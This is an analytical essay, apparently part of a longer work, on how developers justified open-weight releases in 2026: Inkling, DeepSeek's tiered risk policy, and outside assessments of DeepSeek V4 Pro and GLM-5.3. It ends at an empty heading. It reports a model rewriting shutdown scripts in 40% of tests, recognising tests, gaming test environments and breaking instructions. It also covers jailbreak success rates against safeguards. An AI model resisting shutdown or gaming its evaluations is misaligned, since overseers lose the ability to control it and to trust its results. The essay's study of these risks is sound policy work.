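Thinking Machines Lab, a US company led by Mira Murati, published the weights of its language model Inkling on 15 July 2026. Inkling accepts text, images and sound, and answers in text. The company released a smaller version, Inkling-Small, on 30 July, and explained its reasoning a day later in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). It argued mainly from marginal risk, saying that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add much to what people could already do with other open models. Like OpenAI with gpt-oss, it had retrained its models to look for dangerous abilities, but it published only a summary of the results, whereas OpenAI had published its scores.

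### Two questions and a rule

Thinking Machines asks two questions before a release. The first is whether the model is safe, which depends on what harmful tasks it can complete, how accessible it is, and what happens when someone removes its guardrails. The second is whether the ecosystem of organisations and tools that would have to cope with misuse is ready. At a minimum, organisations should be able to patch their systems early or catch attacks in progress, and researchers should be developing ways to use AI for defence.

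The company then applies the rule "choose the most open option the evidence supports". What it learns from one release should guide its decision on the next. A developer might begin with API access for a limited group, widen that to the public with monitoring, and eventually publish the weights. Between API access and publishing the weights is hosted fine-tuning, in which customers retrain the model on the developer's servers. The developer can watch for misuse and end their access. Thinking Machines thinks this provides most of the benefits of openness. It also sells such a service, called Tinker, so it has a commercial reason to favour this option.

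*Beyond the Binary* (2026) had proposed a similar tiered approach in February, with decisions based on demonstrated safety instead of ideology or precedent. Under both approaches, it is hard to decide how much evidence is enough. Thinking Machines says it has not settled what should justify moving to the next stage, what should pause a release, or how to measure readiness. Two people could therefore apply the rule to the same test results and reach opposite decisions. The company plans to publish a more detailed framework that includes stop conditions.

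### The three kinds of evidence

The company ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling, and carried out the fine-tuning study.

| Evidence | Who did the work | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Internal tests | Thinking Machines | Knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and of hacking, and the ability to apply it in realistic settings |
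| | Thinking Machines | Direct requests for harmful content, and behaviour when the model can use tools |
| | Thinking Machines | Harmful prompts paired with harmless look-alikes, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio |
| External tests | Scale AI | Violations of the company's rules for the model |
| | Handshake AI | Conversations about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, and child safety |
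| | FAR.AI | Attempts to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking |
| | Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage, and whether the model notices that someone is testing it |
| Fine-tuning study | Thinking Machines | The most dangerous abilities that retraining could bring out |

This is broader than OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, which retrained the model only for biology and hacking. But Thinking Machines reported the results of all three kinds of work without scores. It described both models' results on the internal tests as "in line with other open-weight models".

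That summary may well be accurate, but readers have to take much of it on trust. OpenAI also concluded that gpt-oss added little, but it published tables in which readers could find the exception, a lead in laboratory troubleshooting. The phrase "in line" could hide a similar lead.

The company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes tests of versions with their refusals suppressed, to estimate what the model could do without safeguards. It also reports that, for loss of control, the company compared Inkling with leading public models and found it materially weaker. That is reassuring about Inkling itself, but it doesn't establish the company's conclusion, because a model can be well behind the best closed models and still ahead of every open one.

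Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, noted that the card was much shorter than US laboratories usually publish.

### The published scores measure refusals

The safety scores that Thinking Machines did publish come from two standard tests. FORTRESS mixes requests about weapons and violence with harmless look-alikes, and StrongREJECT contains unambiguously harmful requests. The table combines the open models from the Inkling card and the *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026). Scores are percentages, and higher is better in every column.

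| Model | FORTRESS, harmful requests | FORTRESS, harmless requests | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 78.0 | 95.9 | 98.6 |
| Inkling-Small | 71.6 | 96.9 | 98.4 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 86.3 | 90.1 | 99.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 77.6 | 90.5 | 98.7 |
| Qwen3.5 | 77.3 | 95.4 | 99.4 |
| GLM 5.2 | 71.3 | 90.0 | 98.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 65.6 | 97.2 | 99.8 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 64.8 | 94.6 | 99.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 54.1 | 98.3 | 99.5 |
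| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.0 | 98.5 | 98.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.0 | 99.2 | 97.4 |

In its launch announcement, *Inkling* (2026), the company said Inkling had the strongest built-in safeguards on FORTRESS of any open model it had compared. Inkling did outscore the five rivals in the announcement, though it led Nemotron by only 0.4 points. Two weeks later, the company's card for Inkling-Small included MiniMax M2.7, which scored eight points higher than Inkling on harmful requests but refused more harmless ones.

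Inkling-Small's score on harmful requests fell from 75.6% in the preview version to 71.6% in the released version. *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) explains that the company had trained the preview for two more weeks on coding tasks. Whether or not that caused the drop, a release record should give scores for the exact version people can download.

As with gpt-oss, refusal scores are little help in judging marginal risk. The company did not publish the relevant results, which are those for the retrained models. For the remaining weaknesses, such as a tendency to go along with harmful role-play, it recommends adding a filter such as Llama Guard. Businesses can do this, but it won't constrain attackers, who will leave the filter out.

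### Was Inkling more dangerous than existing open models?

The general benchmarks in the card indirectly support the company's conclusion. On Terminal Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, Inkling scored 63.8% and GLM 5.2 82.7%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Inkling scored 87.2% and Kimi K2.6 91.1%. Someone looking for help with hacking or chemistry would probably have done better with a model that was already free to download.

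This also makes reproduction cost less important. Inkling uses 41 billion of its 975 billion parameters on each token and trained on 45 trillion tokens, so its main training run took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations by the method used above for GPT-2. On chips with a peak speed of 2,500 trillion operations per second, at 30% utilisation and an assumed $4 an hour, that would cost about $16 million. Few people seeking to misuse Inkling could afford this, but they wouldn't need to reproduce it if GLM 5.2 worked equally well for their purposes.

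Thinking Machines adds that showing a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous capability is "important but not sufficient". A model no more capable than its rivals can still make a harmful ability easier to use. The company therefore also considered Inkling's multimodality, customisation and accessibility, but the published evidence on these is uneven.

Inkling's image input added little to what open models could already do, since Kimi K2.6 had already scored higher on MMMU Pro, a test that uses images (79.0% against 73.5%). The audio results are less clear. Inkling was about level with other open models on two audio tests, but on a third, Audio MC, it scored 56.6%, while the best of the three other open models with published scores got 30.4%. Inkling produces only text, so it cannot clone a voice, but it might help someone search hours of stolen recordings. The 17-language test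 included audio, but it paired harmful prompts with harmless ones, which tests refusals rather than how useful the model would be for such a search.

According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), Thinking Machines was concentrating on customisation instead of trying to beat OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks. To demonstrate this, the company had Inkling fine-tune itself. Inkling wrote the training job, ran it on Tinker and checked the resulting model, which never uses the letter "e". A person with no training experience might use the same ability to remove a model's refusals. The fine-tuning study was meant to find the worst that retraining could produce, not how much skill it takes. Here too the added risk may be small, because better coding models could write the same training job, but the company published no figures on it. At launch it said it was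 still studying how fine-tuning on Tinker affects safety.

**Accessibility.** Even in compressed form, Inkling needs 600 gigabytes of memory, or eight Nvidia H200 chips. Inkling-Small needs 180 gigabytes, or two of the same chips, and scores slightly higher on several coding tests. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, Inkling costs $24 an hour to run and Inkling-Small costs $6. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* also advertises one-click setup for Inkling-Small. But DeepSeek V4 Flash is almost the same size as Inkling-Small, and the two scored the same on an index of general ability reported in Inkling-Small's card. The company could have cited the good evidence on this factor in its own table.

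The conclusion that Inkling added little risk is plausible. Readers can partly check it for text and images, but for audio and ease of retraining they have to rely on the company's statements.

### Ecosystem readiness as a condition

The finding on marginal risk made the second question easy to skip. If Inkling adds nothing to what attackers have, defenders already face the same threat and have little new to prepare for. The company's stated conclusion about Inkling therefore covers only the comparison with existing open models.

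But comparing a release with existing open models sets no upper limit on how dangerous a released model can be. The company opens its case with Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic reported in April 2026 had found thousands of unknown software flaws and written working attacks. Once somebody publishes the weights of a model like that, the next developer can truthfully say that releasing another adds no material risk. The readiness question, whether society can cope with an ability regardless of who released it first, could set a limit, but only if it is answered separately even when the marginal risk is low.

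Readiness is easiest to judge for hacking. Thinking Machines cites Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to Mythos Preview to help them prepare, and compares this to responsible disclosure. The EFF had objected when OpenAI used that term for GPT-2, since nobody could issue a fix for believable fake news. Software companies can patch flaws in their products, so the comparison works much better for hacking. A developer could report how many flaws the early users found and what share they had patched by the proposed release date. There is no comparable count for biological weapons or fraud, where defence depends on vaccines, laboratories, banks and the people criminals try to deceive.

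The company also recognises that defenders learn by using capable models, but that each expansion of access reaches more potential misusers. It suggests starting with vetted defenders and moving through the stages quickly, because lessons from an old model soon become irrelevant. A developer under commercial pressure will find it easier to move quickly than to start with vetted defenders.

### Publishing the reasons afterwards

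The statement appeared 16 days after the release of Inkling's weights and one day after the release of Inkling-Small's, too late for any objection to change either decision. Hugging Face also hosts an independent copy of the larger model, also called *Inkling*, which the company could not recall.

A late justification also raises the suspicion that someone devised the reasons afterwards to fit the decision. Here that suspicion is only partly warranted, because the central argument was public on the day of release. The company wrote in its model card that Inkling "did not present risk of material uplift" beyond existing open models. It also mentioned the outside testers, without naming them, and said it had checked whether the model behaved safely across text, audio and images. The readiness question and the rule about the most open option do not appear in the card, and a reader can't tell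 whether anyone applied them on 15 July. Inkling skipped the intermediate stages, and its weights and hosted fine-tuning became available on the same day.

A developer can have good reasons for waiting to publish, such as giving testers time to agree on what it may publish. As a simple precaution, it could write and date the record before the decision, then publish that version later with any changes marked. Thinking Machines could also have published its statement on 15 July, which would have given critics two weeks to respond before it released Inkling-Small.

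A late statement can still influence later decisions, because outsiders can compare them with it. The company soon provided a test of this.

### The second generation

On 5 November the company launched Inkling 2 Small on Tinker with closed weights, citing the July statement. In *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), the company said it intended to publish the weights the following week, after outside safety testing and red-teaming. Customers could fine-tune the model in the meantime but could not download the results, so fine-tuning did not give them a way to obtain the weights early.

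This was more cautious than the first launch, with good reason. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026), an independent assessment, gave the new model 31 on its index of general ability, 18 points above Inkling-Small. The score on a test of automating work tasks rose from 5% to 46%. These tests measure capability rather than misuse, but the increase is large enough that July's safety results cannot substitute for new ones. The argument from existing models might still hold, since DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat Inkling 2 Small on four of the five coding and research tests for which the company listed both scores.

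A week is enough time for testers to finish work already under way but gives defenders very little time to build anything, so this stage helped more with the first question than with the second. The company also named a date before the tests were complete, which made it more awkward to act on a bad result.

Two weeks later, *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) announced a model that needs about 20 gigabytes of memory and runs on a laptop. The company skipped the hosted stage and published the weights on launch day. Inkling 2 Mini is weaker than Inkling 2 Small but far more accessible, and the company reported that the model beat every open model under 100 billion parameters on DeepSWE, a coding test. Those models are the right baseline for an attacker with only a laptop. The announcement has a long section on whether people can monitor the model's reasoning but none on misuse. A sentence on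 why this model did not need a hosted stage would have shown how the company weighs low capability against easy access.

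## DeepSeek and Z.ai, 2026: a written release policy and outside tests

Thinking Machines had promised to define conditions that would stop a release. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models, published such conditions in a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. DeepSeek restated its commitment to open weights and described which models it would withhold.

Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, assessed the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 at DeepSeek's request. Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, an open model from Z.ai, another Chinese company, and concluded that its weak safeguards gave attackers a significant advantage. Both assessments help show how DeepSeek's rules would work in practice.

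### Four risk areas and two channels

DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation (such as deceiving people on a large scale) and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. 新京报's *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (2026) lists self-replication, self-improvement, resistance to changed goals and power-seeking among the behaviours the policy covers.

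In each area, DeepSeek's testers ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. 刘 explains that DeepSeek distinguishes a model's ability to deceive people from its tendency to do so. This distinction is useful for assessing loss of control, but it matters less for deliberate misuse, because someone with the weights can train away a model's tendency to refuse.

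DeepSeek offers models through its website and API, and also publishes weights, mostly under the MIT licence. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), it now decides separately whether to host a model and whether to publish its weights, so approval for the hosted service does not cover the weights. Before publishing any weights, it must test the model in all four areas without the hosted service's safeguards.

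Testing the model without its external filters is the right starting point, but the refusals trained into the model remain, and an attacker can train them away. The test could therefore produce the same misleading zero that gpt-oss scored on biological threats before OpenAI removed its refusals. DeepSeek would need worst-case fine-tuning to rule that out, and press accounts of the policy do not mention such fine-tuning.

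### The three tiers

DeepSeek compares each model with the strongest open model available for download at the time and with the leading closed models that developers offer through controlled interfaces. It uses the comparison to place the model in one of three tiers in each risk area.

| Tier | Position in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | The applicable safety tests | Standard procedures |
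| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, strict mitigations, a test without service-level safeguards, and consideration of a staged release | Ethics committee |
| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | No release unless a red-line analysis finds a safety margin and the company records it internally | Ethics committee |

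In a red-line analysis, DeepSeek judges how close the remaining risk comes to a level it will not accept. It refers to red-line categories from a framework that Concordia AI published with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. For L2 models, DeepSeek prioritises mitigations that still work after release, which should favour changes to the training data over filters on a server.

The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two deputies. They come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee can invite outside experts when it needs them, but they have no guaranteed seat. DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate safety to be independent of those that manage releases, although the committee that makes the decision includes people from the teams that build and sell the models.

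DeepSeek says it will not go ahead with a release if the remaining risk is unacceptable. It can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

### One model in four areas

Suppose DeepSeek has trained a new model called Heron. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more dangerous ability. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, so a real decision would be less clear-cut.

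| Risk area | Strongest open model | Leading closed model | Heron | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 62 | 80 | 70 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological | 58 | 71 | 41 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 66 | 69 | 72 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 64 | 40 | L2 |
| Average | 56.5 | 71 | 55.75 | Not used |

Heron's average is slightly below that of the open models. A company that used overall rankings would put it in L1 and publish it under standard procedures. DeepSeek would look at each area separately and find that Heron is better at manipulation than any closed model. It would also put Heron in L2 for loss of control, because a tie with the strongest open model is enough for that level.

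DeepSeek cannot release the weights separately for chemistry and manipulation, so the strictest tier governs the whole release. Heron's weights would stay private unless the red-line analysis found a safety margin for manipulation. Meanwhile, DeepSeek could offer Heron on its website with filters if the separate assessment for that channel allowed it.

DeepSeek could also try to train the manipulative ability out of the model. If the score fell from 72 to 60, Heron would be in L1 for manipulation and L2 overall, and the committee could approve an open release. Before relying on the new score, DeepSeek should check how much it would cost to restore the ability. Maiwald and colleagues restored abilities in protein models for less than $80.

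### What DeepSeek writes down

For each harm it identifies, DeepSeek records five things, according to 程茜 (2026) in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. An entry on Heron's hacking ability might look like this:

- **Severity:** criminals could shut down a hospital's computers for several days.
- **Likelihood:** probable within a year, in the judgement of three named experts.
- **Uncertainty and its sources:** moderate, because the testers used simulated networks, and better software might make Heron more effective.
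- **Marginal contribution:** 8 points above the strongest open model, mostly from finding flaws faster.
- **Cumulative contribution:** open models, including Heron, would be 25 points above the best one available a year earlier.

DeepSeek's requirement to give the sources of uncertainty is especially useful because a later reader who learns, for example, that the doubt came from simulated networks knows which new test would settle it. Kapoor and colleagues had already asked for uncertainties and assumptions in their framework. DeepSeek also asks for a cumulative figure, which most earlier records lacked.

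The public part of the record is the model card, which DeepSeek promises to publish with every general-purpose model. It will publish a technical report as well where appropriate. Between them, they must give at least:

- the model's name, version, release date and provider
- its architecture, number of parameters, types of input and output, and context length (how much text it can handle at once)
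- the distribution channels and licence terms
- its intended uses and known limitations
- the data used in training, and how the company handled personal information in it
- a statement that DeepSeek assessed the model under the policy, with the risk areas covered, a summary of the results (including outside tests), the main conclusions and the reasons for the release

The last item fills the most obvious gap in the template by Mitchell and colleagues, which had no place for the reasons behind a release. Critics can also quote it if DeepSeek's next decision contradicts its previous one.

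DeepSeek says its licence and acceptable use terms will cover the harms it has identified. But the MIT licence permits almost any use, as with VibeVoice, so the company will need either a different licence or separate terms, neither of which would stop a criminal.

### What an outsider cannot check

ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek must record the safety margin that decides an L3 release, but has not committed to publishing the full analysis. The model card does not have to include the margin, so a reader might learn that it was sufficient without learning where the red line was, how close the model came to it, or how the experts turned test results into a judgement. The reader also cannot tell whether a committee member objected.

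The problem is worse because DeepSeek sets no numerical limits. A fixed score on one test would soon become outdated and give developers a target to train around, but without numerical limits, a company under pressure can interpret "sufficient" loosely. As 刘 points out, nobody yet knows whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

METR had the same difficulty with OpenAI's internal thresholds for gpt-oss. DeepSeek could do better with little extra effort by showing the whole margin analysis to an outside assessor before an L3 release. The assessor could then confirm publicly that the analysis existed, was written before the decision and supported the conclusion.

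The choice of reference models also needs to be public. Heron's L3 rating for manipulation depends on a closed model that scored 69. If DeepSeek had used one that scored 75, Heron would have been in L2, and the company could have released it without showing a safety margin. A line in the model card naming the reference models and the date would let others repeat the comparison.

### The shifting baseline

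DeepSeek compares each model with the best open one, which exposes it to the "boiling frog" problem, where small increases in risk add up. Suppose the best open model scores 60 for hacking and experts would put the red line at 80. Four developers in turn each publish a model 4 points better than the last. Each can truthfully report a small marginal risk, but open models now score 76, and one more such release would reach the red line.

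L1 releases under DeepSeek's policy can't raise the capability of the best open models, because an L1 model is weaker than one people can already download. Only a model that DeepSeek would place in L2 or L3 can do that, but other developers can publish one without following DeepSeek's policy. Once one of them publishes a model that scores 76, DeepSeek can publish one that scores 75 as L1, with no red-line analysis or committee vote.

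The argument for allowing this is that withholding a weaker model achieves little when a stronger one is already free. That is true for most attackers, but less so if the new model is much smaller, cheaper or easier to use. The strongest open model may need a rack of expensive chips, while a slightly weaker one runs on a laptop. Thinking Machines considered accessibility separately for this reason, whereas DeepSeek bases its tiers on a comparison of the models' capabilities.

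The boundary between L2 and L3 also moves as closed models improve. A level of hacking ability that once put a model in L3 will later put it in L2, although the ability is no less dangerous.

The cumulative field could help with both problems. In the example above, the fourth developer would have to write "16 points" beside its marginal figure of 4, and the people approving the release would see how much open models had advanced in total. This works only if all developers measure from a fixed starting date. If DeepSeek reset the comparison with every release, the cumulative figure would equal the marginal one. The policy also appears to set no cumulative limit for releases, so the committee could record a large number and approve the model anyway.

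The red-line analysis is a better answer because the red line stays the same when a competitor publishes something. For L3, DeepSeek makes the safety margin a condition of release. For L2, it requires the analysis but lets the committee decide how much margin is enough. The gap is at L1, where no red-line analysis is required. The general promise not to release a model with unacceptable risk still applies there, but without the analysis it's hard to see how anyone would notice that a release might break it.

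DeepSeek could close most of this gap with one extra rule. If the strongest open model is close to a red line, any new model of similar ability would get a red-line analysis, whatever its tier. DeepSeek might still release the new model, since the harm may already be possible, but it would have to say that it was relying on someone else's decision and consider whether its own model made the harm easier.

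### Concordia AI's assessment

DeepSeek had previously revealed little about its testing. The *South China Morning Post* reported in 2025 that the company had quietly completed an evaluation of serious risks, but the scope and timing remained unknown, according to Digitimes. Concordia AI disclosed far more in the assessment it published in November 2026.

DeepSeek commissioned and paid for Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia AI says it agreed its fee in advance, designed and ran the tests itself, and gave DeepSeek no chance to review or veto the findings. It had more independence than METR did when reviewing the gpt-oss study, because OpenAI had to approve METR's account.

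Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) reports that the 84-page assessment included 16 tests of ability, 13 of behaviour and 7 of resistance to attack. Concordia compared the model with its predecessor, the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol. It assessed biology and chemistry separately.

| Area | What Concordia found |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | The model can help people find and exploit flaws, but cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
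| Biology | It beats human baselines on some tests and may help with laboratory troubleshooting and reading DNA and protein sequences |
| Chemistry | It knows a lot, but is behind the best models tested in reasoning and in knowledge of hazardous compounds |
| Manipulation | Its covert attempts are easier to spot than its predecessor's; it avoids harmful persuasion more often than before, but less than other models |
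| Loss of control | It has limited ability to copy or improve itself, but without guardrails it rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases |

Concordia judged the model's dangerous abilities to be below those of both the best open models and the best closed models in all five areas. Under the policy DeepSeek published a week later, that judgment would put the model in L1 in every area, and DeepSeek could release it under standard procedures.

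But Concordia also warned that a less capable model is not necessarily safer to deploy. When testers adapted jailbreaks to the model's responses, its safety scores fell by about 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails around the model improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. People who run the weights themselves don't get this protection unless they add their own guardrails.

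Weak resistance to jailbreaks would not change the model's tier, because the tiers compare dangerous ability. That makes sense for skilled attackers, since better refusals would only delay them until someone trained the refusals away. But refusals can stop an amateur who can type a jailbreak but not retrain a large model, and they matter to a company that runs its own copy for customers and assumes it is as safe as DeepSeek's website. DeepSeek should therefore report resistance to jailbreaks in the model card.

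In the shutdown test, guardrails reduced the rate from 40% to 12%, so the 40% is the more relevant figure for an open release. However, Concordia found that the model often showed signs of recognising tests of this type, so it may behave differently in real use, in either direction. Concordia also saw the model look up answers or exploit weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem, though it found few clear cases. Concordia checked the logs for these problems and reported them, which few developers do in their own release records.

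Another limitation is that Concordia tested the model through an API. Concordia could run tests without the extra guardrails, but it did not retrain the weights as an attacker might. The results are therefore better evidence about the model DeepSeek made than about the worst version someone else could make from it.

The assessment also came too late to inform the release. DeepSeek launched the model on 13 August, and Concordia published its findings fifteen weeks later, on 26 November. One of the open models Concordia used for comparison, GLM-5.3, may not have been public in mid-August. A record made on the day of release would have compared the model with those available then, and might have put it in a different tier.

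Concordia had a role in writing the framework that DeepSeek cites. That doesn't make its findings wrong, but assessors with different methods might notice different problems. Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) covers work done a month earlier by another organisation, Fangcun AI.

### GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's warning

Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu AI, had released the weights of GLM-5.3 by early September 2026. Public debate about the model's risks has relied mainly on outside tests. On 17 September, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September.

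*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April because it could build complete software exploits, the programs that turn a flaw into a working attack, without human help. GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on.

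Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, compares the models' ability more directly. GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%), and Mythos Preview did so in 56 (13.7%). If the attempts were independent, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The result supports the claim that the two models are close on this task, but it does not show that they are equally good at finding targets, avoiding detection or managing a long attack.

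Anthropic's exploit results bear on whether Z.ai should have published the weights at all, while its jailbreak results bear on how well Z.ai protected the model. Better protection would have helped most on a hosted service. Z.ai still had reason to add stronger safeguards, because they would have slowed people who lacked the skill or hardware to fine-tune GLM-5.3, but they would not have prevented misuse by a professional team.

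The comparison with Claude is also uneven, because Claude has service-level safeguards that no downloaded model can have. The jailbreaks' failure on Claude is therefore as much evidence about the advantages of closed release as about the quality of Z.ai's safety training.

### Replies to Anthropic

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, replied on 6 October. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than a month, and nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. According to Blanco, Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

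The absence of known attacks after a month is weak evidence against the most alarming predictions. As with OpenAI's search for misuse of GPT-2, most private use would go unnoticed. A company that suffers a break-in may never learn which model helped the attackers write their code. Preparing a serious attack can also take longer than a month. A year without known attacks would be stronger evidence, particularly if investigators had been looking for signs of AI-written exploits.

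Anthropic accepts part of the case for openness. Fasano and colleagues say that defenders can also use GLM-5.3's abilities. A hospital or small software company without access to Anthropic's restricted programme could run GLM-5.3 on its own code. Whether GLM-5.3 helps defenders more than attackers depends on who uses it first, which neither Anthropic's jailbreak tests nor Lambert's observation measures.

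Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells access to closed models, and Z.ai gives away a competitor. A report that the free model is dangerous and Claude is well protected could win Anthropic customers and strengthen the case for rules that suit it. Results that others can repeat therefore deserve more weight. The jailbreak rates for GLM-5.3 can be checked this way because its weights are open. The claim that none of the techniques worked on Claude is harder to verify, since Claude's weights are closed and Anthropic can change its safeguards at any time.

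CAISI's assessment makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented the concern. CAISI sells no models, though it belongs to a government that competes with China in AI. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a third group, the security company Irregular, found that GLM-5.3 succeeded at multi-stage attacks. In separate tests, Irregular found that the model broke its instructions. That is a reason to check how a model reached its answers before treating a high score as proof of skill, as Concordia did with DeepSeek's model.

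These tests can show what GLM-5.3 does, but only Z.ai can explain why it published the model, including which risks it considered, which models it used as a baseline and whether it thought about releasing the model to defenders first.

### GLM-5.3 under DeepSeek's rules

If CAISI was right that GLM-5.3 beat every other open model, it was at least L2 for cyberattacks under DeepSeek's policy. That policy would have required Z.ai to complete a red-line analysis, apply strict mitigations, get a committee's approval and consider releasing the model in stages. Safeguards that simple techniques defeat at least 64% of the time would probably not meet the requirement for strict mitigations.

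Whether GLM-5.3 was L3 depends on which closed models it is compared with. It was close to Mythos Preview on the exploit test, but Anthropic had offered that model only to selected organisations. If such restricted models count, GLM-5.3 may have reached L3, and under DeepSeek's rules Z.ai could have published it only after recording a safety margin. If only models available to ordinary customers count, or if newer closed models were clearly better by September, L2 is more likely. DeepSeek will have to specify which models count before its rules can be applied consistently.

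GLM-5.3 also raised the baseline for everyone else. DeepSeek can now publish a model with nearly the same hacking ability and classify it as L1 for hacking, even if its own committee would have refused to publish GLM-5.3. The example of a competitor's model that scores 76 is therefore plausible.

### How long a closed model stays ahead

By early September, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, an open model had come close to it on one important task. This fits the estimate in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that open models were roughly four to eight months behind closed ones. The estimate is for general ability, and the gap may be longer or shorter for a particular kind of misuse.

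A developer deciding whether to withhold a model can use the lag as a rough estimate of how long withholding it would keep similar abilities from people who depend on free downloads. A well-funded group might build its own model sooner. The lag also depends on decisions like Z.ai's, so it would grow if the leading open developers adopted rules like DeepSeek's and applied them strictly.

The lag also affects DeepSeek's own tiers. A model that DeepSeek withholds as L3 today could be L1 within a year if other developers publish something better, even if its own abilities haven't changed. DeepSeek should therefore date each tier rating and say when it will review it. Otherwise it may withhold a model long after withholding it has stopped being useful, or release it automatically because other developers have published better ones.

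Defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted programme, before GLM-5.3 appeared. The share that the software's owners had patched by September would better measure what the delay achieved.

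## What governments ask developers to record

DeepSeek wrote its own release policy and can change it at any time. Developers have less freedom where a government specifies what they must record. In the European Union, developers of the most capable models must give regulators a written justification for each release, and California requires a public report. US federal guidance on misuse risk has been in draft since 2024. None of these governments asks developers to estimate what it would cost someone else to reproduce the model.

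### The EU's basic documentation

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose models, which can do many different kinds of task. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission roughly defined these as models that were trained with more than 10²³ operations and can produce language or turn text into images or video. Meta's OPT-175B would qualify, at 4.3 × 10²³ operations. GPT-2 would not, because its training used far less computation, and ESM3 and Evo 2 would probably not, because they produce biological sequences.

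Under Article 53 of the Act, the developer has to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, can ask to see it. The law firm AKD describes a standard form for the purpose in AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The documentation includes:

- the release date, distribution channels, licence and acceptable use policy
- the architecture, number of parameters, and types of input and output
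- the main design choices and the reasons for them
- where the training data came from and how the developer prepared it
- the computation, time and energy that training took

This documentation describes the model well but is a poor record of a release decision, because the developer has to explain its design choices but doesn't have to explain why it published the weights. Companies that build products on the model receive separate information about its abilities and limits.

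A developer can skip both sets of documentation if it publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use under a free and open-source licence, but it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The Commission interprets "free and open-source" strictly. The MIT licence qualifies, but a licence that forbids commercial use does not, and neither does one like Llama 2's, which excludes the largest companies.

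The exemption makes some sense because anyone can test published weights. But outsiders cannot tell from the weights which risks the developer considered before release or which options it rejected. The exemption also means that developers with the most permissive licences have to record the least, even though their releases are the hardest to control afterwards.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives the timetable. The rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers, which include demanding information and ordering recalls, were due to start a year later. The amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned other parts of the Act.

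### Models with systemic risk

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act defines by their unusually high capabilities and wide reach. Regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can contest this presumption, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

Inkling is just over the threshold, at an estimated 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is well under it, having used 2.1 million chip-hours, which comes to 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations at 30% utilisation of chips with a peak speed of about 990 trillion operations per second. The presumption therefore does not cover gpt-oss-120b, even though OpenAI tested it thoroughly in 2025.

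Someone who fine-tunes another developer's model generally takes on these duties only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. METR worried that a biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss extensively and publish the result. That start-up would almost certainly stay under the limit, so it could publish the more dangerous version without creating any new record.

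### The Safety and Security Model Report

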